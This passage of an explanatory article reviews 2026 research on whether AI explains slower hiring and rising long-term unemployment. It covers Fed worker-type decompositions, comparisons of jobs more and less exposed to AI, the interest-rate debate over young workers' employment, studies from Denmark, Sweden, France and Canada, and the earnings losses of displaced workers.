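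Such increases have normally followed recessions. But the share can also rise for a while when layoffs fall, because fewer people are newly unemployed. Long-term unemployment as a percentage of the labor force is therefore a better guide to how many people are stuck in unemployment. That figure rose until the summer of 2025 and has since stayed close to 1.1 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026).

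Long-term unemployment as a share of all unemployment rose most among midcareer workers with at least four years of college, from 22 percent in 2018–19 to 29 percent in the latest year. College graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but the gap has narrowed.

Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, found that newly unemployed people were getting jobs nearly as readily as before, while the chances of getting a job had fallen much further for people out of work for 27 weeks or more. They had previously seen this gap widen only in recessions.

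This does not show that long searches ruined people's skills, because people who find work easily leave the pool first, and those who remain had poorer chances from the start. O'Trakoun's figures are also less alarming when compared with earlier years. In the year to July 2026, 14.3 percent of the long-term unemployed found work in an average month, a far smaller share than in 2022 but about the same as in 2016 and 2017.

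### The Richmond Fed's worker groups

Borovičková and Macaluso wanted to know whether the slowdown had hit everyone or mainly people whose work AI can do. Age and education were not enough for this, because two people who look identical on those measures can have very different working lives. They therefore sorted people by their work histories, using a method by Hie Joo Ahn, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin:

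- *Primary* workers, about 55 percent of the population, are almost always employed.
- *Secondary* workers, about 14 percent, are firmly in the labor force but often between jobs. They make up most of the unemployed.
- *Tertiary* workers, about 31 percent, spend much of their time outside the labor force.

They then split the primary and secondary workers by whether their current or most recent occupation scored above or below the median for AI exposure, which made five groups. Programmers, financial analysts and engineers score high, while construction workers, food service workers and personal care aides score low.

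The Richmond Fed's *Appendix* (2026) gives the formula for each group's contribution to the slowdown:

change in overall exit rate = Σ (change in group's exit rate × its average share of the unemployed) + Σ (change in group's share × its average exit rate)

The exit rate is the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, whether they find a job or stop looking. If one group makes up 20 percent of unemployed people and its exit rate falls by 10 percentage points, while the rate for the rest of the unemployed falls by 5, the overall rate falls by 6 points. The smaller group accounts for 2 of those points, or a third of the fall, although its own rate fell twice as far.

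The actual results for July 2023 to March 2026 were similar, so highly exposed primary workers account for at most about a third of the slowdown, even though they had the steepest fall. Borovičková and Macaluso found that secondary workers in less exposed occupations contributed the most of any group. These workers and less exposed primary workers together account for roughly half of the slowdown. Changes in the mix of unemployed people explain less than 3 percent.

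### Is the common part "aggregate"?

The two economists call movements that all groups share "aggregate" and treat the growing gap between primary and secondary workers as a sign of structural change. They attribute the structural part to AI because the gap is widest for exposed primary workers. This is a sensible first approximation, but it can overstate or understate the structural part.

The calculation would count AI's indirect effects on workers with low AI exposure as aggregate. If people who lose office jobs to AI spend less in restaurants, the restaurants hire fewer cooks, who score low on AI exposure. Graduates who can't find office work because of AI may also apply for restaurant jobs, which makes the cooks' search even longer.

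An ordinary shock that hit mainly office jobs would look like a structural change. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed economists list cutbacks in technology, fewer managers and cuts to government contractors among the possible reasons why skilled people were finding work more slowly. AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026) reported on a New York Fed study that attributes most of the rise in unemployment among recent graduates to remote work, because it has made firms more reluctant to hire inexperienced people. AI can partly do many of the jobs that people can do from home.

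| What happens | Job-finding in exposed occupations | Job-finding in other occupations | Diagnosis under the Richmond Fed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending falls across the economy | Falls | Falls | Aggregate, correctly |
| AI replaces office work, with no wider effects | Falls | Little change | Structural and due to AI, correctly |
| AI replaces office work, and the people affected spend less and compete for other jobs | Falls most | Falls | Partly aggregate, although AI caused all of it |
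| High interest rates or earlier overhiring hit offices hardest | Falls | Little change | Structural and due to AI, although neither is true |

A similar gap between exposed and less exposed primary workers in the early 2000s is a reason for caution. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute it to the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com crash had just put many programmers and analysts out of work, and a temporary slump in technology would explain equally well why the gap soon closed.

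The gap between primary and secondary workers also looks less unusual when compared with earlier recessions. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso report that primary workers' chances of finding a job fall most in every recession. In the Great Recession they fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for secondary workers, a gap of 9 points. Between November 2022 and September 2025 they fell by 13 points, compared with 2 for secondary workers, a gap of 11. The recent gap is only slightly larger than the one in the Great Recession. It is more unusual that secondary workers were hardly affected, which is hard to explain by a general fall in spending.

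That finding is hard to reconcile with the large contribution of less exposed secondary workers to the overall slowdown. The dates differ, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The exit rate also includes people who stop looking for work, and these exits have slowed too. When someone keeps searching instead of giving up, the exit rate falls even if no employer has cut hiring. So the "roughly half" may not be half of the slowdown in hiring.

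The exposure score is another weak point. It comes from a paper that Michael Webb first circulated in 2019 and measures how far an occupation's tasks overlap with the wording of AI patents. Because it predates ChatGPT by three years, the score may be too low for jobs that consist mostly of writing and answering questions. If such a job falls below the median, its workers' difficulties count toward the less exposed half. Macaluso acknowledged in the interview that exposure scores are "all somewhat theoretical", because they do not record which tasks people have stopped doing at work.

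So the figure of at most a third is not a firm upper limit on AI's effect. It would be too low if AI had wider effects or the score were out of date, and too high if office hiring slumped for other reasons. Even a correct figure would not distinguish a skill mismatch from a fall in demand for human labor. The survey would record the same eight-month job search for a programmer who lacks the skills employers want as for one whose employers want fewer programmers.

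### Two slowdowns

The San Francisco Fed economists grouped people by education, which avoids the problems with AI scores. Between January 2023 and January 2026, the job-finding rate fell by 30 percent among unemployed college graduates and by 18 percent among those with some college. It rose among those who had not finished high school. Between 2006 and 2009, the rate fell by 45 percent overall and declined at every level of education. The recent difference by education is some of the best evidence against a simple spending shortfall.

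The formula u = s/(s + f) leaves out people who start work straight from outside the labor force, for example from school or from caring for children. They make up about two-thirds of the people who start work after a period without a job. The monthly chance that someone outside the labor force starts work fell from 4.9 to 4.2 percent. It fell by 23 percent among people with only a high school diploma but did not fall among college graduates.

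The second slowdown looks more like a general weakening of demand, or a return to normal after the unusually strong hiring of 2022. The job-finding rate of unemployed people is 25 percent, at the bottom of its usual range of 25 to 30 percent.

Unemployment can also rise because more people start looking for work. The research group Employ America found that labor force participation had risen strongly among people aged 30 to 64 over three years, and argued that this explained much of the increase in unemployment. With more people competing for the same jobs, everyone's search would take longer, even if employers hired as many people as before.

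### Exposed workers and new entrants

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. Ahn and Carollo, at the Federal Reserve Board, found the same. Because these studies agree with the Richmond Fed's result, Webb's score alone is unlikely to have produced it, though all three studies use the same household survey.

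In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco came to a different conclusion with data up to September 2025. Young unemployed people from the most exposed occupations were finding work about as fast as other groups. The change was among people entering the labor force. The share who went into a highly exposed job without first being unemployed had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023.

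Part of the disagreement arises because the survey lists unemployed people under their last job, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who worked in a café during college and now can't get a programming job counts as an unemployed food service worker. This makes unemployment look higher in less exposed occupations and lower in exposed ones. Atkinson and Yamco avoided the problem by classifying entrants under the job they got. Borovičková and Macaluso did not classify entrants this way. They found only a modest decline in job-finding among new entrants and did not analyze them further.

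In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped searching. They found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common, which fits the New York Fed's explanation.

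Kaymak and Alexander Cline found that young graduates' job-finding rate had been declining for decades, starting well before AI, and that their advantage over high school graduates was at its smallest since the late 1970s (summarized in All4Ed, 2026). A comparison that starts in 2022 may attribute some of that decline to AI.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' troubles between April 2023 and December 2025 to the fall in total job openings, and a smaller share to demand for AI-related jobs. Like the Richmond Fed's breakdown, this one doesn't fully separate the two causes, because any openings that AI eliminates also lower the total.

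### The missing white-collar jobs

Slow hiring without layoffs should gradually reduce the number of people in office work, and there is some evidence of this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group. According to the report, white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 between April 2023 and the autumn of 2026, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, and they wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

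The decline of 700,000 is more certain than the gap of 1.5 million. The larger number compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million expected from the old trend, so it is sensitive to small changes in that trend. The gap disappears if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

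Some of the missing jobs may also come back. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) describes an IT services firm that had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. The firm may start hiring again if it decides against AI, but those jobs may be gone for good if it adopts AI successfully. For now, the data look the same in both cases.

Growth in the rest of the economy is evidence against a severe shortfall in overall spending. It also means that 1.5 million missing jobs don't necessarily leave 1.5 million people unemployed, because some of the people who would have had those jobs are working elsewhere, perhaps for less pay.

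## What comparisons of exposed and less exposed jobs show

Extending an old trend is an unreliable way to estimate how many jobs there would be without AI. More often, economists compare jobs that AI can do, called exposed jobs, with jobs that it can't over the same period. These comparisons show that employers in the United States and several other countries have been hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. They don't show whether AI has reduced the total number of jobs, and economists disagree about how much of the difference in hiring comes from the rise in interest rates in 2022.

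### The missing intercept

Suppose employment falls by 10 percent in exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the rest. Researchers use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI, so they attribute the 4-percentage-point difference to AI. The comparison excludes the 6 percent decline that both groups share. This helps if a recession caused that decline, but if AI caused any of it, the estimate misses that part of AI's effect.

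Most studies make the comparison with a regression, which in its simplest form is:

change in employment = a + b × exposure

If exposure is 1 for the exposed occupations and 0 for the others, b is −4 and a is −6. The number b measures how much worse exposed jobs did than other jobs. AI may also have changed the intercept, a, but the comparison cannot show by how much. Economists call this problem the *missing intercept*. Studies that cover several periods usually give each period its own intercept. Dominski and Lee do so in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), and explain that these terms "absorb any change common to all occupations in a period".

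If employment falls by 10 percent in exposed jobs and by 6 percent in less exposed jobs, the comparison gives an estimate of 4 points. If the two groups are equally large, total employment has fallen by 8 percent, and the same estimate is consistent with AI having caused none, some or all of that fall. If AI affected only exposed jobs, it caused 2 points of the fall. If the less exposed jobs disappeared because people who had lost exposed jobs were spending less, AI caused all 8 points. If high interest rates cut both groups by 8 percent while AI moved two jobs in every 100 from the exposed group to the less exposed one, AI caused none of the fall.

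Spillovers between the groups can make the estimate too large or too small. In the table, each group starts with 100 jobs, and AI eliminates ten jobs in the exposed group.

| What happens next | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Estimated effect | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people stay out of work, and nothing else changes | 90 | 100 | 10 points | 10 |
| All ten move into new jobs in the less exposed group | 90 | 110 | 20 points | 0 |
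| The ten people spend less, and other employers cut six jobs | 90 | 94 | 4 points | 16 |

The estimate is largest when AI costs no jobs overall and smallest when it costs the most.

If laid-off clerks take jobs that cooks would have had, unemployment rises among cooks instead of clerks, because unemployment statistics classify people by their last job. A Brookings research review describes a study in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. AI may have done little harm, but a finding like this could also arise if workers from exposed occupations were taking jobs that others would have had.

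Finding no gap between exposed and less exposed jobs doesn't prove that AI has caused no job losses. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) calculates how large an effect such findings exclude, assuming no spillovers related to exposure. Comparing regions instead of occupations doesn't avoid spillovers, because people commute and move, as *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

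### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The paper follows a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task.

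Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

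Nearly half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, there were about 51 exposed jobs and 47 others, so total employment in this age group had fallen by only 2 percent. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 63 of them, which makes the shortfall 12 jobs for every 100 young workers employed in November 2022.

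The reason the other jobs grew determines which number is closer to AI's effect. If youth employment would have grown by 10 percent everywhere without AI, then young people lost 12 jobs per 100 to AI. But some graduates who couldn't get office work may have taken other jobs. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. In that case, young people lost fewer than 12 jobs per 100 to AI.

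Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. This is a reasonable reading of the totals, though total employment might have grown faster without AI.

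Anthropic separates requests for its Claude models to do a task from requests for help with one. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks, but not in those where they mostly ask for help. The declines were steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways. Both patterns are what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

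Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for some of these differences, using firms with records going back to 2018.

| Other differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
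| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three factors included, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller figure is better if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate with this data because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

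Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs also followed different trends before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That relative level has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain that way, because relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level by late 2022 and then kept falling.

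In the American Community Survey, a large national household survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records for a similar period. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They disagree mainly on education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau had revised its population weights, which may explain some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some young people may have gone to small firms outside the sample.

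### Did interest rates cause the gap?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If high rates caused the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, then the gap reflects a spending shortfall that hit office industries hardest, and lower rates should close it.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates are the explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but their arguments deserve attention.

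They find it implausible that AI caused the decline so quickly. Nearly half of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found by 2025 among young software engineers and customer service workers took place before July 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting firms build ChatGPT's technology into their own software in March 2023, and it released a version with security guarantees for companies that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

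Job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply over the rest of the year. If employers stop replacing people who leave, employment falls some months later, so a decline that begins in November could result from decisions they made in the spring.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that exposed jobs are in industries that react strongly to borrowing costs and uncertainty. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

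Their most original argument is that when the youngest age group spans only a few years, a hiring freeze unrelated to age or AI can look as though employers were cutting back on young workers in particular. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22–25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group now has workers at only three of its four ages, so it shrinks by 25 percent. Each older group loses its oldest workers but gains as many from the group below, so its size doesn't change.

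The hiring-freeze example alone does not explain why young people did worse in exposed jobs than in others. For that, hiring must have slowed more in exposed occupations, as the job advertisements suggest, or those occupations must depend more on hiring people in their early twenties. Both may be true, since many exposed jobs require a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among people aged 18 to 21. They also found that the rate at which people age out of the youngest group had not changed much, but that rate doesn't change in the hiring-freeze example either, so this finding doesn't answer the objection.

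#### The Stanford reply

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his coauthors responded by measuring how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. They found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The youth gap appeared both in occupations that react strongly to rates and in those that don't.

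That measure comes from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, that interest rates hit workers in easily automated jobs especially hard. The measure uses data from before 2020, does not distinguish workers by age, and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to junior office staff in 2022.

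The Stanford economists partly conceded the point about timing. When they compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, the gap became statistically significant only in 2024. They wrote that the earlier decline was probably due at least in part to other factors. Comparing workers within a firm removes any change that affects its whole staff, such as a hiring freeze. But it also removes any effect AI has on the whole staff, so it can't measure AI's total effect on employment (the "missing intercept" problem).

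Their August update adds that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, although interest rates had stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. But a gap can keep widening even if its cause does not get worse. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers, a quarter of them leave the age group or the job each year, and employers normally hire 25 replacements. If hiring drops to 20 a year and stays there, the number of young workers falls to 95, 91, 88 and 86 over four years. The interest-rate explanation still has to account for why hiring did not recover when rates fell.

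#### Other evidence on the timing

Tucker's Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), used government records that match workers to employers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compares industries in each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Hires fell immediately after the release of ChatGPT. Unexpected changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

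Tucker also found some signs that trends had changed around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by the number of people employed, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk.

The timing of an immediate fall in hiring suggests that AI caused it, but hardly any employer could have replaced staff with a chatbot within weeks. Some firms may have paused hiring because they expected AI to improve. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment that casts doubt on this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could do, but they didn't change their hiring plans.

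*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) compares US job advertisements in exposed and less exposed occupations in each quarter from 2018 to 2025. The gap between the two groups opened before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. If AI were the cause, the groups should have moved together until late 2022 and then separated. Advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations also moved roughly in parallel, which is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly removing beginners' jobs. These results don't contradict the payroll data, because a gap in employment can keep growing while the gap in advertisements stays steady, as the hiring example above shows.

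Sweden offers a similar test, because its central bank raised rates in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found that vacancies then began falling in occupations at every level of AI exposure. Simply comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones would miss this shared decline. After the rate rise, vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent relative to others. The estimate of a further fall after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Exposed occupations in Sweden are no more sensitive to interest rates than others, so another cause, perhaps the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may explain why their vacancies fell further.

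Lodefalk and colleagues got a different result when they compared occupations within individual employers, using monthly payroll records for the whole country. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. The decline came mostly from reduced hiring, as one might expect in a country where the newest employees are usually the first to be laid off. A closely related study found no comparable effect in Finland, and differences in method don't seem to explain why.

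Frank and colleagues used US unemployment insurance records to estimate the share of workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups who were drawing benefits. This share is normally lower in groups more exposed to AI. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, and it tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once their model allowed exposed occupations to react differently to that rate, adding a separate effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Leaving the interest rate out of the model produced a large apparent effect of AI.

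Those records leave out most new graduates, who rarely qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analyzed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally. This looks more like a weak market for graduates than a problem limited to work that AI can do.

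The findings are easier to reconcile if the cause changed over time. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain the decline in 2022 and 2023 better than AI does. They are less convincing explanations for 2025 and 2026, when borrowing costs were lower and firms had much better AI. AI plausibly caused part of the gap in those later years, though remote work and pandemic schooling could also have lasting effects on young people.

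### Denmark, France and Canada

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had better information on who used AI. In late 2023 and 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers from 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to employment records. They compared people whose employers encouraged chatbots with people whose employers didn't. Although chatbots were widespread, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, with little statistical uncertainty. Employment of young workers had declined in Denmark too, but Iscenko and Curto Millet report that workplaces that adopted AI did not account for the decline.

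The Danish result is good evidence against large early effects on people who use AI at work. But it predates the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. It also comes from comparing workplaces, so it wouldn't show a change that affected them all, such as every employer hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022 employers in France had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not clearly differ from employment elsewhere. When fewer people leave, an employer needs fewer recruits to keep the same number of staff, so young people can have trouble getting hired even though the number of jobs hasn't fallen. The French Treasury considers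 it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment from studies like these.

The Bank of Canada compared unemployed people's chances of finding work in 2015–19 and 2025. In 2015–19, a worker whose job AI could affect completely had an estimated monthly chance of finding work 2.2 percentage points lower than a worker whose job it couldn't affect at all. In 2025, the gap was 13.9 points. The risk of losing a job hardly changed. No real job is at either extreme, so these figures exaggerate the differences between actual workers. For two jobs 0.3 apart on the 0-to-1 exposure scale, the gap grew by about 3.5 points.

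Canadian employment data look less worrying. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's AI exposure. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence linking AI to the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Both sets of results can be right, because people may find it harder to get a job while total employment is still growing.

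A slowdown common to all jobs does not affect the estimated gap between exposed and less exposed ones, however many people it keeps out of work. In Canada, for example, firms have hired fewer people since late 2022 regardless of AI exposure, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. That slowdown has good explanations other than AI, including trade disputes with the United States. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* adds that a rapid increase in temporary residents brought more competition for the kinds of jobs young people usually get.

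Studies disagree partly because they use different exposure scores. Several clerical occupations, for instance, score high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that studies based on different scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. But the US youth gap does not depend on a single score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores and found with each that youth employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10 to 13 percent.

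### Experience or a hiring freeze?

The age gap may reflect differences in skill. AI can do much of what people learn from textbooks, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer will accept a delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that require a lot of practical experience, and employment of young workers grew more slowly in those that rely on formal knowledge. The second pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates.

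But experienced workers also differ from beginners in that most already have a job. When employers stop hiring without laying people off, older workers keep their jobs whether or not AI could do the work. The age gap would then reflect who happened to be looking for work.

The evidence is divided between these explanations. The parallel fall in junior and senior job advertisements suggests a general freeze, as does Borovičková and Macaluso's finding that job-finding slowed most among exposed workers who are normally almost always employed. These workers had difficulty finding a new job after losing one, despite their long experience. But a general freeze doesn't explain why youth employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Lodefalk and colleagues also cite a study of 285,000 US firms in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior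 employment hardly changed.

Employers are advertising fewer exposed jobs at both levels, so neither explanation amounts to a skill mismatch. Experience may help someone get hired ahead of others, but people get most of it by working, so a course can't easily provide it.

There is also little sign that graduates learned the wrong things. Frank and colleagues used university syllabi to measure how much students' courses covered tasks that language models can do. After the release of ChatGPT, graduates with more of this coursework found their first job slightly faster. Students choose their own courses and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, so the coursework may not have caused the difference. But if AI had made skills such as writing and coding worthless, these graduates would probably have taken longer than others to find work.

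A shortage of entry-level jobs could still create a skill mismatch later. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that employers who stop taking on beginners will have fewer experienced people to choose from. An accounting firm that hires no juniors in 2026 may be unable to find a senior accountant in 2036, even if many accounting graduates are looking for work.

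## What the records of laid-off workers show

Comparisons of occupations can show where employers are hiring less, but not what happens to a person whose job disappears. For that, economists follow *displaced workers* for years after a layoff. These are people who lost a job because the employer cut it. They lose more when unemployment is high, and also when their old occupation has come to require new skills. The state of the labor market and the worker's skills therefore both matter, but records of individuals can't show how large the shortage of jobs is.

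### Measuring what a layoff costs

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 when an insurer cuts the job, and $42,000 in a new job five years later. By then, similar clerks who kept their jobs earn $54,000, so the layoff costs the clerk about $12,000 a year, or 24 percent of the old salary. Comparing only the clerk's old and new salaries would put the loss at $8,000 a year.

This kind of comparison goes back to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). An earlier version (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) describes the data. The three economists had quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers, along with information about their employers. Among people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed.

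The records do not give the reason someone left. To find people who had probably lost their jobs involuntarily, Jacobson and colleagues looked at those leaving firms whose employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. They then estimated an equation that, in words, is:

earnings = worker's usual level + effect of the calendar quarter + effect of age and sex + δₖ + random variation

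Here δₖ is the effect of a layoff on earnings k quarters later. The term for a worker's usual earnings removes permanent differences between workers, and the term for the quarter removes changes shared by workers who stayed. The equation also includes quarters before the layoff, because a struggling firm may cut pay or hours before it cuts jobs.

Displaced workers' long-term earnings losses averaged 25 percent a year. The losses began before the layoff and were large even for people who found work at similar firms. In the published version of their study, Jacobson and colleagues report that losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labor market and the worker's former industry.

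The Pennsylvania study is limited as evidence about unemployment because it includes only workers who had some earnings in every calendar year. About 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, so the study leaves them out. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, but others had not found work, and a shortage of jobs harmed these people most.

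The method also leaves out any harm that laid-off workers shared with people who kept their jobs. If AI had held the other clerks' pay at $50,000 instead of $54,000, the measured loss in the example would be only $8,000. This is the same missing intercept problem that arises when comparing occupations.

Later researchers tested a more familiar objection, that firms lay off their weakest workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. They compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. This comparison does not depend on whom managers chose to dismiss, and it gave very similar results.

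### Losses in good and bad labor markets

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) applied the method to national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They concentrated on men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees that then shrank by at least 30 percent within two years and stayed smaller. Unlike the Pennsylvania study, theirs includes years in which a displaced worker earned nothing.

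They added up each group's losses over 20 years and expressed the total in years of previous pay. They discounted later losses at 5 percent a year, so a dollar lost ten years after the layoff counts as 61 cents.

| National unemployment rate when the job ended | Average loss, in years of previous pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

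Laid-off workers lose an average of about 1.4 years of pay when unemployment is below 6 percent, and about twice that when it is 8 percent or more. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, compared with 25 percent less in an expansion. Earnings then recovered at about the same pace in both groups, so ten to twenty years later the men who lost their jobs in a recession were still earning 15 to 20 percent less than expected, compared with about 10 percent less for the other group.

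Workers' skills are unlikely to change much in the year or two between a boom and a slump, so this is good evidence that the job market they enter affects how much they lose. The highest figure is less certain than the rest because unemployment reached 8 percent in only about two of the 26 years studied, both in the early 1980s. Some factory jobs that disappeared then never came back, so part of the loss may reflect skills that had become less valuable. Across all the years, unemployment explains about a quarter of the variation in losses.

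The results also can't show whether jobs were scarce because of weak spending or a fall in demand for human labor.

But even when unemployment was below 5 percent, the men lost more than a year's pay on average. Something other than a shortage of jobs must account for much of that loss.

Applying the table to 2026 is also risky. Unemployment of 4.0 percent would put the expected loss at about one year's pay. But that rate is low because layoffs are few, not because hiring is fast, so laid-off workers may lose more than the table predicts.

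### When the old job requires new skills

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change in the worker's old occupation. They argue that new jobs in the occupation require skills that some displaced workers lack, so those workers move to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills are still useful.

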